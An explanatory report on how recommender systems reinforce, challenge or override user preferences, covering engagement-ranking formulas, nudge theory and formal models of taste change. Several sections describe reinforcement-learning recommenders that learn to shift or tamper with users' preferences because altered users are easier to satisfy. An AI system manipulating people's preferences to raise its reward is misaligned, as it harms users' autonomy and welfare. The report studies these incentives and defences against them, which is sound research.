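# Recommender systems that reinforce, challenge or override users' existing preferences

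## Three ways a recommendation can relate to what a user wants

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (videos, posts, products, jobs) for each user. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies mostly adopted the technique in the 2010s, according to Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Recommenders now pick almost everything people watch on TikTok and a good part of what they see or hear on YouTube, Instagram, X, Netflix and Spotify. These services use recommenders because they hold far more material than anyone has time for.

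A recommendation reinforces a preference when it offers what the user already prefers. It challenges the preference when it openly presents an alternative, or a reason to reconsider, and leaves the choice to the user. It overrides the preference when, without asking the user to reconsider, it leads them to a choice they would not otherwise make or sets aside an instruction they gave. Applying these definitions takes care because "what the user wants" has several meanings, and the system learns about wants from behaviour that its earlier recommendations helped to produce.

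### How a ranking recommender works

X, formerly Twitter, has the best documented large recommender system because it published much of its code in 2023 and again in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 code from the screen back to its inputs. When a user opens the For You feed, the software collects about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. It drops posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model predicts 15 probabilities, such as the probability that the user will like, reply to or repost it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. Finally, it adds advertisements and other modules, such as suggestions of accounts to follow.

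The core of this fits on one line:

score = Σ wₖ · pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will respond in way k, and wₖ is the value the platform assigns to that response. This method, usually called engagement-based ranking, orders items by how likely the user is to click, watch, like or reply.

The model estimates these probabilities from how similar users have responded to similar posts. The estimates are poor for any single person. Narayanan put the share of recommended posts that users engage with at under 1 per cent on most platforms, and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. But across millions of people, the estimates are accurate enough to matter a great deal.

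Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicting a reply, which is forecasting, from choosing how much weight a reply gets in the ranking, which is a judgement the platform makes. In 2023 X weighted a predicted reply at 13.5, a retweet at 1.0 and a like at 0.5. In an invented example, post A has a 10 per cent chance of a like, 2 per cent of a retweet and 1 per cent of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. Post B has double the chance of a like and of a retweet but only a 0.1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores about 0.154 and ranks below post A. In August 2026 X published weights that cut the reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, post A scores 0.12 and post B 0.145, so the order flips even though nothing about the user has changed.

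Other platforms have made similar adjustments. Narayanan found in leaked company documents that Facebook at one point counted a reshare as worth 30 likes. In 2020, Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 after noticing that viral posts more often contained misinformation. No real service ranks items by engagement alone. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula that adds points for predicted likes, comments, shares and viewing time, then subtracts points for the probability that the item is clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. X applies further multipliers after the sum. At the default settings in the code, a reply from someone the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, of its score.

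### Revealed, stated and ideal preferences

A woman opens a video app after dinner, and most nights she watches celebrity gossip. If a survey asks what she wants the app to show her, she says nature documentaries. If someone asks what she would like to want at that hour, she says she wishes she felt like putting the phone down and reading a novel.

The gossip is her revealed preference, what she appears to want judging by behaviour such as clicks or watch time. The documentaries are her stated preference, what she says she wants when asked. The novel is her ideal preference, what she says she would like to want. Ideal preferences are close to what philosophers call second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Brown takes this idea from Harry Frankfurt, whose standard example is an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it.

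Platforms rely on revealed preference mainly because they have so much data on it. Netflix began by suggesting films that a user would probably rate highly, which at least required asking people for their opinions. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data. But a single view is weak evidence of what a user wants. Brown imagines a viewer stopping on a video for twelve seconds. The viewer may enjoy such videos and want more, may have found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, may have watched it out of hatred, or may not have been watching at all because a spouse had started talking. The record is the same in every case, so a system that looks only at behaviour will recommend more videos like that one.

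More data does not solve this problem. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot recover both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it. The woman's viewing record is equally consistent with her loving gossip and choosing well, or loving documentaries and choosing badly when tired. Deciding between these explanations requires an assumption about what counts as choosing badly, which click data does not contain.

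Surveys are also imperfect, because people do not always report honestly and the wording of a question can change the answer. Ideal preferences are even harder to establish, since there is no agreed test for them. Franklin and colleagues note that many fields use an "idealized preference", meaning what a person would want after reflection, with full information and no pressure. They doubt that this definition is sufficient on its own. Some people feel that their truest preferences come out in emotional moments rather than calm ones, so whether calm reflection is the right standard depends on what the person thinks of it. Studies of recommenders have to ask real users, so they mostly measure only self-reported preferences.

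### Why every ordered list is a choice architecture

The vocabulary for studying how people's choices are steered comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, which affects what people choose. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it removes an option.

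Thaler and Sunstein also meant nudges to help the person nudged. Jesse and Jannach (2020) note in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* that airline sites use the same techniques to sell extras that passengers do not need. Such uses would not count as nudges under a strict reading of Thaler and Sunstein. Most writers on digital design call a technique a nudge whether or not it helps the user, which lets them identify nudges without first deciding whom they benefit.

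A ranked list nudges users in at least two ways. It shows only a small subset of the options, which Jesse and Jannach class as a hiding nudge, and it places some of that subset above the rest, which is a positioning nudge. Position matters a lot because people rarely reach the bottom of a list, so most users never see the lower items even though they are available. According to Instagram, users in 2016 missed 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds before the company began ranking them.

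Designers can't avoid influencing what users choose, because something has to come first. A chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) favours whoever posts often and posted recently, even though it looks neutral, and an alphabetical list favours items near the start of the alphabet. Knowing that a recommender influences choice therefore tells us very little about it, and it is more useful to ask what kind of influence it has. Researchers disagree about how strongly nudges work in practice, which is a separate question.

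Jesse and Jannach collected 87 nudging mechanisms from the literature, which vary widely. Some change the order of options or set a default, and these can work on a person who never notices them. Others remind people of a goal they set earlier or spell out the consequences of a choice, and these work only if the person takes in the information. Both kinds meet the definition of a nudge, so distinguishing a challenge from an override requires a further test.

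### Two questions that sort recommendations

A recommendation that does not depart from the user's preference reinforces it. If the recommendation departs from the preference and the service invites the user to think about the difference, it is a challenge. If there is no such invitation, the departure is an override, but only if it leads the user somewhere they would not otherwise have gone or goes against something they had asked for.

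The question about invitation has a basis in the ethics of influence. Franklin and colleagues cite Sunstein's view that an attempt to change behaviour is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They add that people have preferences about how their preferences form. For example, someone may be glad to acquire a taste for opera through a friend's enthusiasm but would object to being tricked into the same taste.

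Neither question can be answered without specifying which preference is meant. If the app shows gossip to the woman in the example, it reinforces her revealed preference and departs from her stated one. It also overrides her stated preference if she pressed "not interested" on gossip last week, because the app is then ignoring an instruction. If she told the app nothing and would have searched for gossip anyway, the recommendations go against her stated preference without leading her to anything new.

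Suppose a recipe site has learned that a user likes rich, unhealthy food. Jesse and Jannach suggest that it could keep truthfully recommending such dishes while visibly highlighting the healthier ones in the same list. With a note saying that one dish has half the salt, this is a challenge, because the user sees the alternative and the reason for it and can ignore both. If the site quietly moved the healthier dishes to the top and the favourites to page three, it would be attempting an override, even if its operators had good intentions. A bare badge such as "Amazon's Choice" falls between a challenge and an override. The shopper can see the badge but not the reason for it, and it is not always clear whether the highlighted product is best for the shopper or for Amazon.

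Recommendations of unfamiliar songs are harder to classify. Suppose a music service plays a listener a song far from anything in her history, and she loves it. Calling this an override seems wrong, even though it fits the literal definition, since she would not have chosen the song and nobody asked her to reconsider anything. The mistake is to describe her preference too narrowly. She likes certain artists, but she also wants to hear music she will enjoy, and the song satisfies that wish even though it departs from her usual taste. Services deliberately mix unfamiliar items into the list to find out whether the user likes them. Engineers call this exploration, and Narayanan remarks that it may also lead users to acquire new interests.

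Her delight only partly settles how the recommendation relates to what she wanted. Suppose the service recommended the same song because a record label had paid for the slot. She enjoys it just as much, but the service did not choose it as its best guess at what she would enjoy, and if she learned of the payment she might reasonably feel steered. A description of the recommendation should therefore include the reason for it, as well as the song and her reaction. Repeated playing may also have produced some of her liking, so a user's approval afterward is weaker evidence about a recommendation than approval beforehand.

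Recommendations can also make people reflect when no one invited them to. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". As far as anyone can tell, the services were only matching a pattern in her behaviour, so this was reinforcement by design, even though it led her to reflect a good deal. Brown compares her with an invented character, Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees conservative religious posts in her feed, concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and pulls away from her family. The software was responding only to the neighbourhood she lives in. The contrast is a good reason to classify a recommendation by what the service openly shows the user, and to measure the thoughts that follow as an effect, since an invitation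 to reconsider is worth much less if the user has to guess what prompted it.

### A worked example

Suppose a video app ranks by a mixture of two numbers. One is the probability that the user clicks. The other is the value the user places on the item when asked, on a scale from 0 to 1. A weight L, also between 0 and 1, sets the balance:

score = (1 − L) × click probability + L × stated value

Suppose a gossip clip has a click probability of 0.60 and a stated value of 0.2, while a documentary has a click probability of 0.30 and a stated value of 0.9. (Real click rates are far lower, but larger numbers are easier to follow.) If stated value has weight L and click probability has weight 1 − L, the gossip clip scores 0.60 − 0.4L and the documentary scores 0.30 + 0.6L. Both score 0.48 when L = 0.3. The gossip clip ranks higher below that weight and the documentary above it.

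The app might also have a sponsored item with a click probability of 0.20 and a stated value of 0.20. An advertiser has paid for a boost of 0.5, which the app adds at the end of the calculation, so the item scores 0.70 whatever L is.

| L | Gossip clip | Documentary | Sponsored item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

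Without the sponsored item, the app reinforces the user's revealed preference at L = 0 and her stated preference once L passes 0.3. The sponsored item matches neither preference, but it ranks first until L passes two thirds. If the app shows it there without comment and she watches it instead of something else, the app has overridden her preferences. A small "sponsored" label helps by telling her about the payment, but it gives her no reason to compare the item with what it displaced.

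X used boosts of this kind in its 2023 code, which multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue badge by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not, as Bekavac and Mayer document. In the example, multiplying by 4 would lift the sponsored item from 0.20 to 0.80 and put it first. Multiplying by 2 would give 0.40, enough to beat the documentary at L = 0 but not the gossip clip. The 2025 code no longer applies these multipliers. The prediction model still uses badge status, but the release does not show what effect it has. Narayanan warns in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that doubling a score does not double an audience, because the score affects reach only through a long series of interactions between users and the ranking.

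The weight L also has real counterparts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) came out of a workshop whose 18 participants, most of them from large platforms, saw much unused potential in signals other than engagement and named the shortage of good data as one of the main obstacles. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that ranking posts by stated preference reduced angry and partisan content but might also strengthen echo chambers, so it would be a mistake to treat L = 1 as the ethical setting. No value of L helps with the novel, because the app can rank only the items it has, and an evening away from the app is not one of them.

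### Serving a taste and strengthening it

So far, "reinforcing" a preference has meant only serving it. Many critics of social media use the word in a stronger sense, to mean that the preference itself grows. This would be a preference shift, a change in what the user wants rather than in what they choose from the list shown. The two are very easy to confuse in activity logs.

Suppose the woman clicks on any gossip clip she sees with probability 0.6. In January her list of ten clips includes two about gossip, and she clicks on 1.2 of them on average. By March the app has learned from her clicks and shows her eight, of which she clicks on an average of 4.8. Her taste has not changed, since she still clicks on 60% of the gossip clips she sees, but her gossip viewing has quadrupled and would look like a growing obsession on a chart.

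To find out whether a user's taste has changed, a researcher needs a measurement that the recommender does not control, such as showing her the same fixed menu or asking her the same questions in January and in March. Tastes also change with age, friends and the news, so the researcher needs to compare her with similar people who did not get the recommendations. Measuring how well a list serves a taste is much simpler, because it requires only the list and the user's preference at a single moment. A recommender can do very well on this measure and leave the taste unchanged, or even bore the user until she loses it.

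There are still reasons to take the stronger claim seriously. Franklin and colleagues review psychological research in which people first do something, for whatever reason, and then come to like it. If this holds for scrolling, a recommender partly creates the preferences it later serves, and some designs might even profit from doing so.

### The baseline problem

A recommender's effect is measured against an alternative, called the baseline, which people often leave unstated. Suppose 60 per cent of what a viewer watches under the recommender is gossip. If a random selection from the catalogue would have led to 10 per cent, the recommender added 50 percentage points. If a list of the most popular clips would have led to 55 per cent, it added 5. If a chronological feed from the accounts she follows would have led to 70 per cent, it cut her gossip viewing by 10 points. All three can be true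 of the same viewer on the same evening, so a claim that an algorithm "pushes" people toward something is incomplete without a baseline.

Overrides inherit this difficulty directly, because "a choice they would not otherwise make" is itself a comparison.

A recent study of X shows why it matters what a recommendation is compared with. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how a team led by Ziv Epstein and Michael Bernstein surveyed 715 users about their values and scored the posts in each user's For You and Following feeds against the answers. Compared with the Following feed, which contains posts from accounts the user has chosen, the For You feed was more likely to give prominence to posts at odds with the user's values than to posts in line with them. The Following feed is a sensible baseline, but it isn't free of recommendation, because X suggests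 accounts to follow inside the For You timeline, and users presumably followed some of their accounts as a result.

The same thing happens inside the training data. Suppose a viewer likes two channels equally but, like most people, opens items at the top of the screen more often than those lower down, perhaps three times as often. If the app puts one channel first and the other fifth, its log will show a three-to-one preference that does not exist. Unless engineers correct for position, the next list will put the same channel first again because the log appears to justify it. Engineers do try to correct for this, and Narayanan counts it among the field's standard technical challenges. But they cannot recover from the log how the viewer would have responded to items she never saw. Li and Gao raise a similar objection to research on the spread of misinformation. They argue that records of what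 people shared on a platform already reflect what its ranking showed them, so researchers cannot use the records alone to distinguish human attention from the effects of the software's design.

Random assignment is the best remedy available. If a platform randomly gives half its users a different feed, the two groups start out alike, and later differences are due to the feed. This method has three limits. First, the result depends on which alternative feed the other half received. Second, it can depend on how long the trial runs. Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Third, both groups use a platform that the recommender has already shaped. A user assigned to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have spent years learning what the ranking algorithm promotes, so the trial estimates the effect of one person leaving the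 algorithm, which may be quite different from the effect of everyone leaving it.

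## Formal models of recommenders that change tastes

In a formal model, the modeller avoids the measurement problem by assuming what a user wants and how those wants respond to what the user sees, then works out how a given recommender would affect that user. This can show which designs would gain from changing tastes and which of the usual measurements would miss the change, but it can't establish that YouTube or Spotify has changed anyone's taste, because the modeller chose how the user's tastes respond.

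### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips without really deciding to. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it. If the bowl had held salad, a refill would have been fine. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it can't observe happiness, so it goes by how much they consume.

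The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model counts only the reflective self's satisfaction as the user's welfare. Items arrive one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it has a realistic idea of how visits tend to turn out. Four quantities describe the situation:

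- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more
- W, what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere
- q, the "span" of the content, which is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants to go on
- p, the "moreishness" of the content, which is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self

A visit has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of those items brings a net gain of v − W. The second lasts for as long as the impulsive self keeps going, on average p/(1 − p) items, and each of those costs the user W and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives

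value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the value comes out negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Moreishness adds to the length and subtracts from the value, which is the whole difficulty. With W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
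| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A platform that tunes its feed toward longer visits would see steady improvement down to the fourth row, after which the user deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest visits leaves the user with a value of zero. They offer this as an explanation for why some people use a service heavily and then go "cold turkey".

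Visits also get longer when the content improves. If q rises from 0.8 to about 0.89 with no moreishness, the average visit again lasts nine items, but it is now worth 18 to the user. So a platform whose average visit grows from five items to nine can't tell from length alone whether the value to the user has risen from 10 to 18 or dropped from 10 to 6. An A/B test, in which the platform gives two groups different versions and compares their behaviour, does not help if it compares only visit length.

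Moreishness can be good for users, because the qualities that hook people often please them too. If each item's value rises with moreishness, for example as v = 3 + p, the user does best at p ≈ 0.55, where a visit is worth about 11.5. Visits keep getting longer until p ≈ 0.94, where they are worth nothing. Increasing engagement therefore helps this user only until p reaches about 0.55, and nothing in the log marks that point.

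Engagement can also be a poor guide to value when users have no impulsive self. A long series of instructional videos might hold someone for ten items worth 1.5 each when five items worth 3 each would have been enough. With W = 1, the long series yields a net value of 5 and the short one 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most valuable content, it must be either more moreish or both longer in span and lower in value. In the salad case, where nothing in the catalogue is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

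A platform can find out which case it is in by asking people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If q exceeds p, satisfaction eventually rises with length, and if p exceeds q, it eventually falls. A platform can also ask how long people meant to stay, since the time they stay beyond that is p/(1 − p). Reducing this excess to zero would be a poor goal, though, because it is also zero for someone who never opens the app. The model can also represent a break reminder as an item with little value and little moreishness. Adding one does almost nothing to a feed of salad, but it can shorten visits to a feed of chips and leave the user better off.

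*Ranking by engagement* (2023) gives a reason to think that real platforms do better than the one in the model. It argues that platforms want engagement as a means to an end and would choose retention (whether people keep coming back) if the two conflicted. They don't rank by engagement alone, partly because clickbait drives people away. In the two-self model, retention is a coarse measure for any single user, who keeps coming back whether the value is 10 or 1. It becomes more useful across many users with different values of W, since those with better things to do leave first.

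During the second phase of a visit, the service, without asking, keeps the user viewing past the point where her reflective self wanted to stop. This overrides her preferences without changing them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that past viewing doesn't affect what users want later, which is why they distinguish moreishness from addiction.

### Why planning ahead rewards changing the user

A second group of models lets users' preferences change. An example with two items and two periods shows why a recommender can have an incentive to change them. Content X gives a user satisfaction of 0.5 in every period. Content Y gives 0.3 at first, but after one exposure the user acquires a taste for it and it gives 0.8. A system that considers only the current period picks X, since 0.5 is more than 0.3, and picks X again in the second period because the user has still not seen Y. A system that plans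 over both periods picks Y, since 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 is more than the 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 from X. Judged by the user's original taste, however, showing Y twice is worth only 0.6, compared with 1.0 for X.

| Shown in both periods | By taste as it changes | By original taste | By taste after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Y | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The planning system maximises total satisfaction, and it changes the user's taste only because a user with the new taste is easier to satisfy. The strength of this incentive depends on the weight it gives to future satisfaction. If it multiplies second-period satisfaction by a factor g, Y has the higher total only when 0.3 + 0.8g exceeds 0.5 + 0.5g, which means g above two thirds. Y's advantage grows with more periods. Over three periods without discounting, the totals are 1.9 for Y and 1.5 for the alternative.

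Services have been moving toward this kind of planning through reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the largest total reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes bring more reward than others. A service may have more content for one taste, and people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A third reason is that users whose choices are easy to predict are easier to serve.

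In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh showed that a standard algorithm called Q-learning learned to shift the content preferences of simulated users. The result depends on how they modeled users' psychology. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) explains that Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated users became more polarized after seeing opposing political views, an effect that a 2018 field study had reported for social media. This particular strategy would not work on people who do not respond that way.

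### Learning how tastes move, and setting a limit

Carroll and colleagues proposed that, before anyone uses a new recommender, a company should estimate how it would shift users' tastes. Their method starts from logs of which lists each user saw and what the user picked. It represents each taste and each item as a string of numbers, and multiplies the two to get the item's score for that user. Because the logs record picks but not tastes, the method links them by assuming that users are more likely, but never certain, to pick higher-scoring items.

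A neural network then uses a user's history up to some moment to predict their taste at the next moment. Nobody can check that prediction directly, but combined with the choice rule it predicts what the user will pick from the next list, so the network can be trained on the user's actual picks. Once trained, the network can simulate how a user would respond to a recommender that the company has never deployed. It predicts the user's taste, simulates a pick from the list that the new recommender would offer, adds the pick to the history and repeats the process.

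The forecast doesn't show which shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they more or less trust and treat large departures from those as suspect, without trying to define a bad shift. One safe shift is no shift at all. Another, which they call natural, is the way tastes would move if the user saw random recommendations. This is a practical stand-in for what they would really like to know, which is how tastes would develop in someone able to see and weigh the entire catalogue. To measure a departure, they score the items the user picked under the new recommender by the taste the user has developed, then subtract the same items' score by the safe taste. In the two-item example, Y departs from the original taste by 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 and X by 0. A planner that adds the original-taste score to its own total gets 2.0 for X and 1.7 for Y, so it goes back to X.

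They tested this on simulated users, with 10,000 histories of ten steps each. Tastes were directions on a circle, and everyone began near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there. They also tended to adopt tastes for whatever they expected to see. The table shows the engagement that four recommenders earned, scored by three different tastes (the totals include small rounding differences).

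| Recommender | Taste at the time | Initial taste | Taste under random lists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The planning system earned 31 per cent more engagement than the one-step system, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value by users' initial tastes. Adding the penalty reversed this but reduced the planner's engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree. The penalized planner's high total is also less impressive than it looks, because the planner was designed to maximize that total.

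In a harder test, the company has only the learned network and no access to users' true psychology. Planners trained entirely inside the learned simulation scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, so the penalty still helped. The network's estimates were less reliable. Judged by the tastes users would have had under random lists, the unpenalized planner's true score was −1.09, but the network estimated 2.05. Its estimates still ranked the recommenders in the right order but made the worst one look considerably safer than it was.

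All of these results are simulated, and Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that a planner could gain from manipulation. They note that this may not be true of real settings, that real tastes probably change in more complicated ways, and that in 2022 nobody had measured how much harmful influence recommenders have in practice. Much of the work since has stayed theoretical, although researchers have begun to use randomized trials to observe feedback between recommendations and behaviour on live services. The standard mathematics of planning assumes one fixed reward function, which scores every outcome. Carroll's later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), instead uses a separate reward function for each state of a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and allows the AI system's actions to move the person from one state to another.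 Under this model, existing methods for aligning AI with human wishes can reward questionable influence, and it is unclear which reward function should score any given step.

### Changing tastes without planning to

A recommender that looks only one step ahead can still do harm. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a bandit algorithm, a type used for news and music, which recommends something, observes the response and updates its estimate of what the user likes. The algorithm treats tastes as fixed, but in the model they drift toward whatever it recommends. Under some conditions it still learns users' tastes correctly. Algorithms that spend more time on exploitation (showing what already seems to work) and less on exploration can polarize tastes. The paper cites a 2021 model by Rossi and others with a similar result, in which less random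 news recommendations were more effective and made opinions more extreme.

Equations of this sort rest on an assumption about how people's tastes drift. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models to simulate the users. Each simulated shopper had a profile drawn from a real person's Amazon history, with about 4,900 shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys. In each of 15 cycles, a recommender offered five products, the language model picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the picks. Every five cycles, the language model also revised the shopper's profile to reflect the shopper's purchases.

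The range of product categories on offer shrank for nearly every recommender. Different shoppers' lists also overlapped. Overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items on the two lists, so two lists of five with one item in common score 0.11. For office products, the final overlap was 0.223 and 0.138 for two conventional recommenders, and 0.108 and 0.064 for two newer generative ones, which produce a product's code piece by piece. This pattern did not hold for toys, where one generative system had the lowest overlap, at 0.014, and the other had the highest, at 0.057.

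These numbers measure the lists, which can narrow without any change in tastes. The simulated shoppers also had to choose one of the five products every time and could not search, complain or leave, and their original profiles anchored every revision. Narrowing could well be faster or slower with real shoppers, so Yang and colleagues' comparison between types of recommender is more useful than their absolute figures.

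The concern in most of these models is that the recommender will override the user's taste, but Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto is concerned with boredom. His model, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, assumes that enjoyment of a style first rises with exposure and later falls, in an inverted U. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight illustrates this with hip-hop, which radio resisted for years and which many listeners needed time to appreciate. An algorithm testing hip-hop on disco fans in 1978 would have measured low engagement, correctly predicted that it would stay low, and stopped recommending the style.

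Knight finds two ways for a service to go wrong. It may model familiarity perfectly but evaluate its experiments over weeks or months, when tastes take years to form. Or it may treat familiarity as quality. It then keeps playing a favourite until people are sick of it, and its forecasts stay accurate as long as its behaviour doesn't change. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a pattern in the model called straddling. The service alternates between a good item it has overplayed and a mediocre one it shows just often enough to confirm that it is mediocre, and never learns that a rest would restore people's enjoyment of the good one. In the version that treats familiarity as quality, exploration eventually falls to zero. In 1,000 simulated trials, Knight also found that moderate prediction error improved long-run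 enjoyment, because mistakes rested the favourites and exposed people to unfamiliar items. Too much error reduced enjoyment again.

Salvador (2026) stresses in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that the model contains no data from any service's users. A service could also add variety on purpose without making its predictions worse. Some evidence even points the other way. In the Netflix experiment in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), with 8.5 million users, better recommendations moved viewing from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. However, this finding concerns how viewing spreads across the catalogue, and a viewer can get bored with a moderately popular title too.

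Knight advises services to judge recommendations over longer periods. In the two-item example, a longer horizon makes it profitable to change the user's taste. These conclusions are consistent because the arithmetic is the same whether Y is hip-hop or political outrage. Telling these cases apart requires deciding whose assessment of the new taste should count.

### Whose preferences should judge a shift

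Before the change, the user would choose X, which is worth 1.0 to her, over Y, which is worth 0.6. After the change, she would choose Y, now worth 1.6 to her, over X, still worth 1.0. If the earlier preferences always decide, nobody should ever lead anyone to an acquired taste, and a service that followed this rule literally would keep people's tastes from changing, which Carroll and colleagues say they do not want. If the later preferences always decide, any successful shift in preferences is justified, however it came about.

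Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose asking what people prefer about their own preferences, including what their ideal preferences would be. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he has noticed how much cooking he is missing. A recommender that gradually changed his taste would help him, while one that never showed him mushrooms because he never clicks on them would reinforce a taste he does not want.

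They raise the same objection to "natural" shifts. They think penalizing the wrong kind of change is promising, but that a random list is a poor way to identify it. Random recipes would probably not teach anyone to like mushrooms, so a careful programme that did would be penalized as a large departure. They argue that causal analysis of the preference change can't fix this, because a welcome change and an unwelcome one may have the same cause.

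How the change comes about matters to people too. Ashton and Franklin hold that engineering it without permission can be manipulation even if the person knows it is happening and understands how it works, so they suggest asking for consent. If a recommender could forecast how an item would affect someone's tastes, the service could warn them first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone labelled a fan of 1970s musicals can say that the interest has passed. In this report's terms, consent would turn an override into a challenge. But it depends on the kind of forecasts that Carroll and colleagues' network got wrong by making effects look more benign than they were, and people would soon stop reading the warnings if they came with every clip.

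Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a further loophole, in which a recommender first changes a user's higher preferences and then changes the ordinary ones with the user's full approval. They leave open how easy this would be. Higher preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary ones. Walking past a fast-food restaurant, for example, changes what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. Higher preferences can still change, for instance when someone develops a chronic illness. Asking users about their higher preferences early and keeping the answers would at least show whether those preferences had later changed, and experiments on ideal preferences suggest that people can answer such questions.

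### Testing the standard "as judged by themselves"

Nudge theorists hold that a good nudge makes people better off, as judged by themselves. Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, trace this standard to the liberal political tradition and give two reasons for it. It respects people's own judgments, and people are uniquely well placed to know whether a choice has helped them.

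Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three situations, which match the models above fairly well. In the first, people already know what they want and the nudge helps them find it, as a good search tool does when it reinforces existing preferences. In the second, people have a self-control problem. Kleinberg's user is in this situation, and the standard works for her because her reflective self judges the clips in the second phase a waste of time both before and after the visit. In the third, which includes X and Y, the standard gives no single answer, because people would be content with any of several outcomes or their preferences afterward depend on the nudge they received.

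*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) reports an everyday example from Sunstein's exchange with the economist Robert Sugden. An employer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she prefers it. Had the default been an expensive plan with fuller coverage, she would have preferred that one. So whichever plan the employer makes the default passes the test.

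This difficulty is greater for larger changes. Philosophers call an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have known without it and also changes their core preferences. The encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example. For life-changing choices of this kind, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard is indeterminate, since people might be happy either way. They think direct measures of welfare may settle some cases, although it is doubtful whether two such different lives can be compared on one scale.

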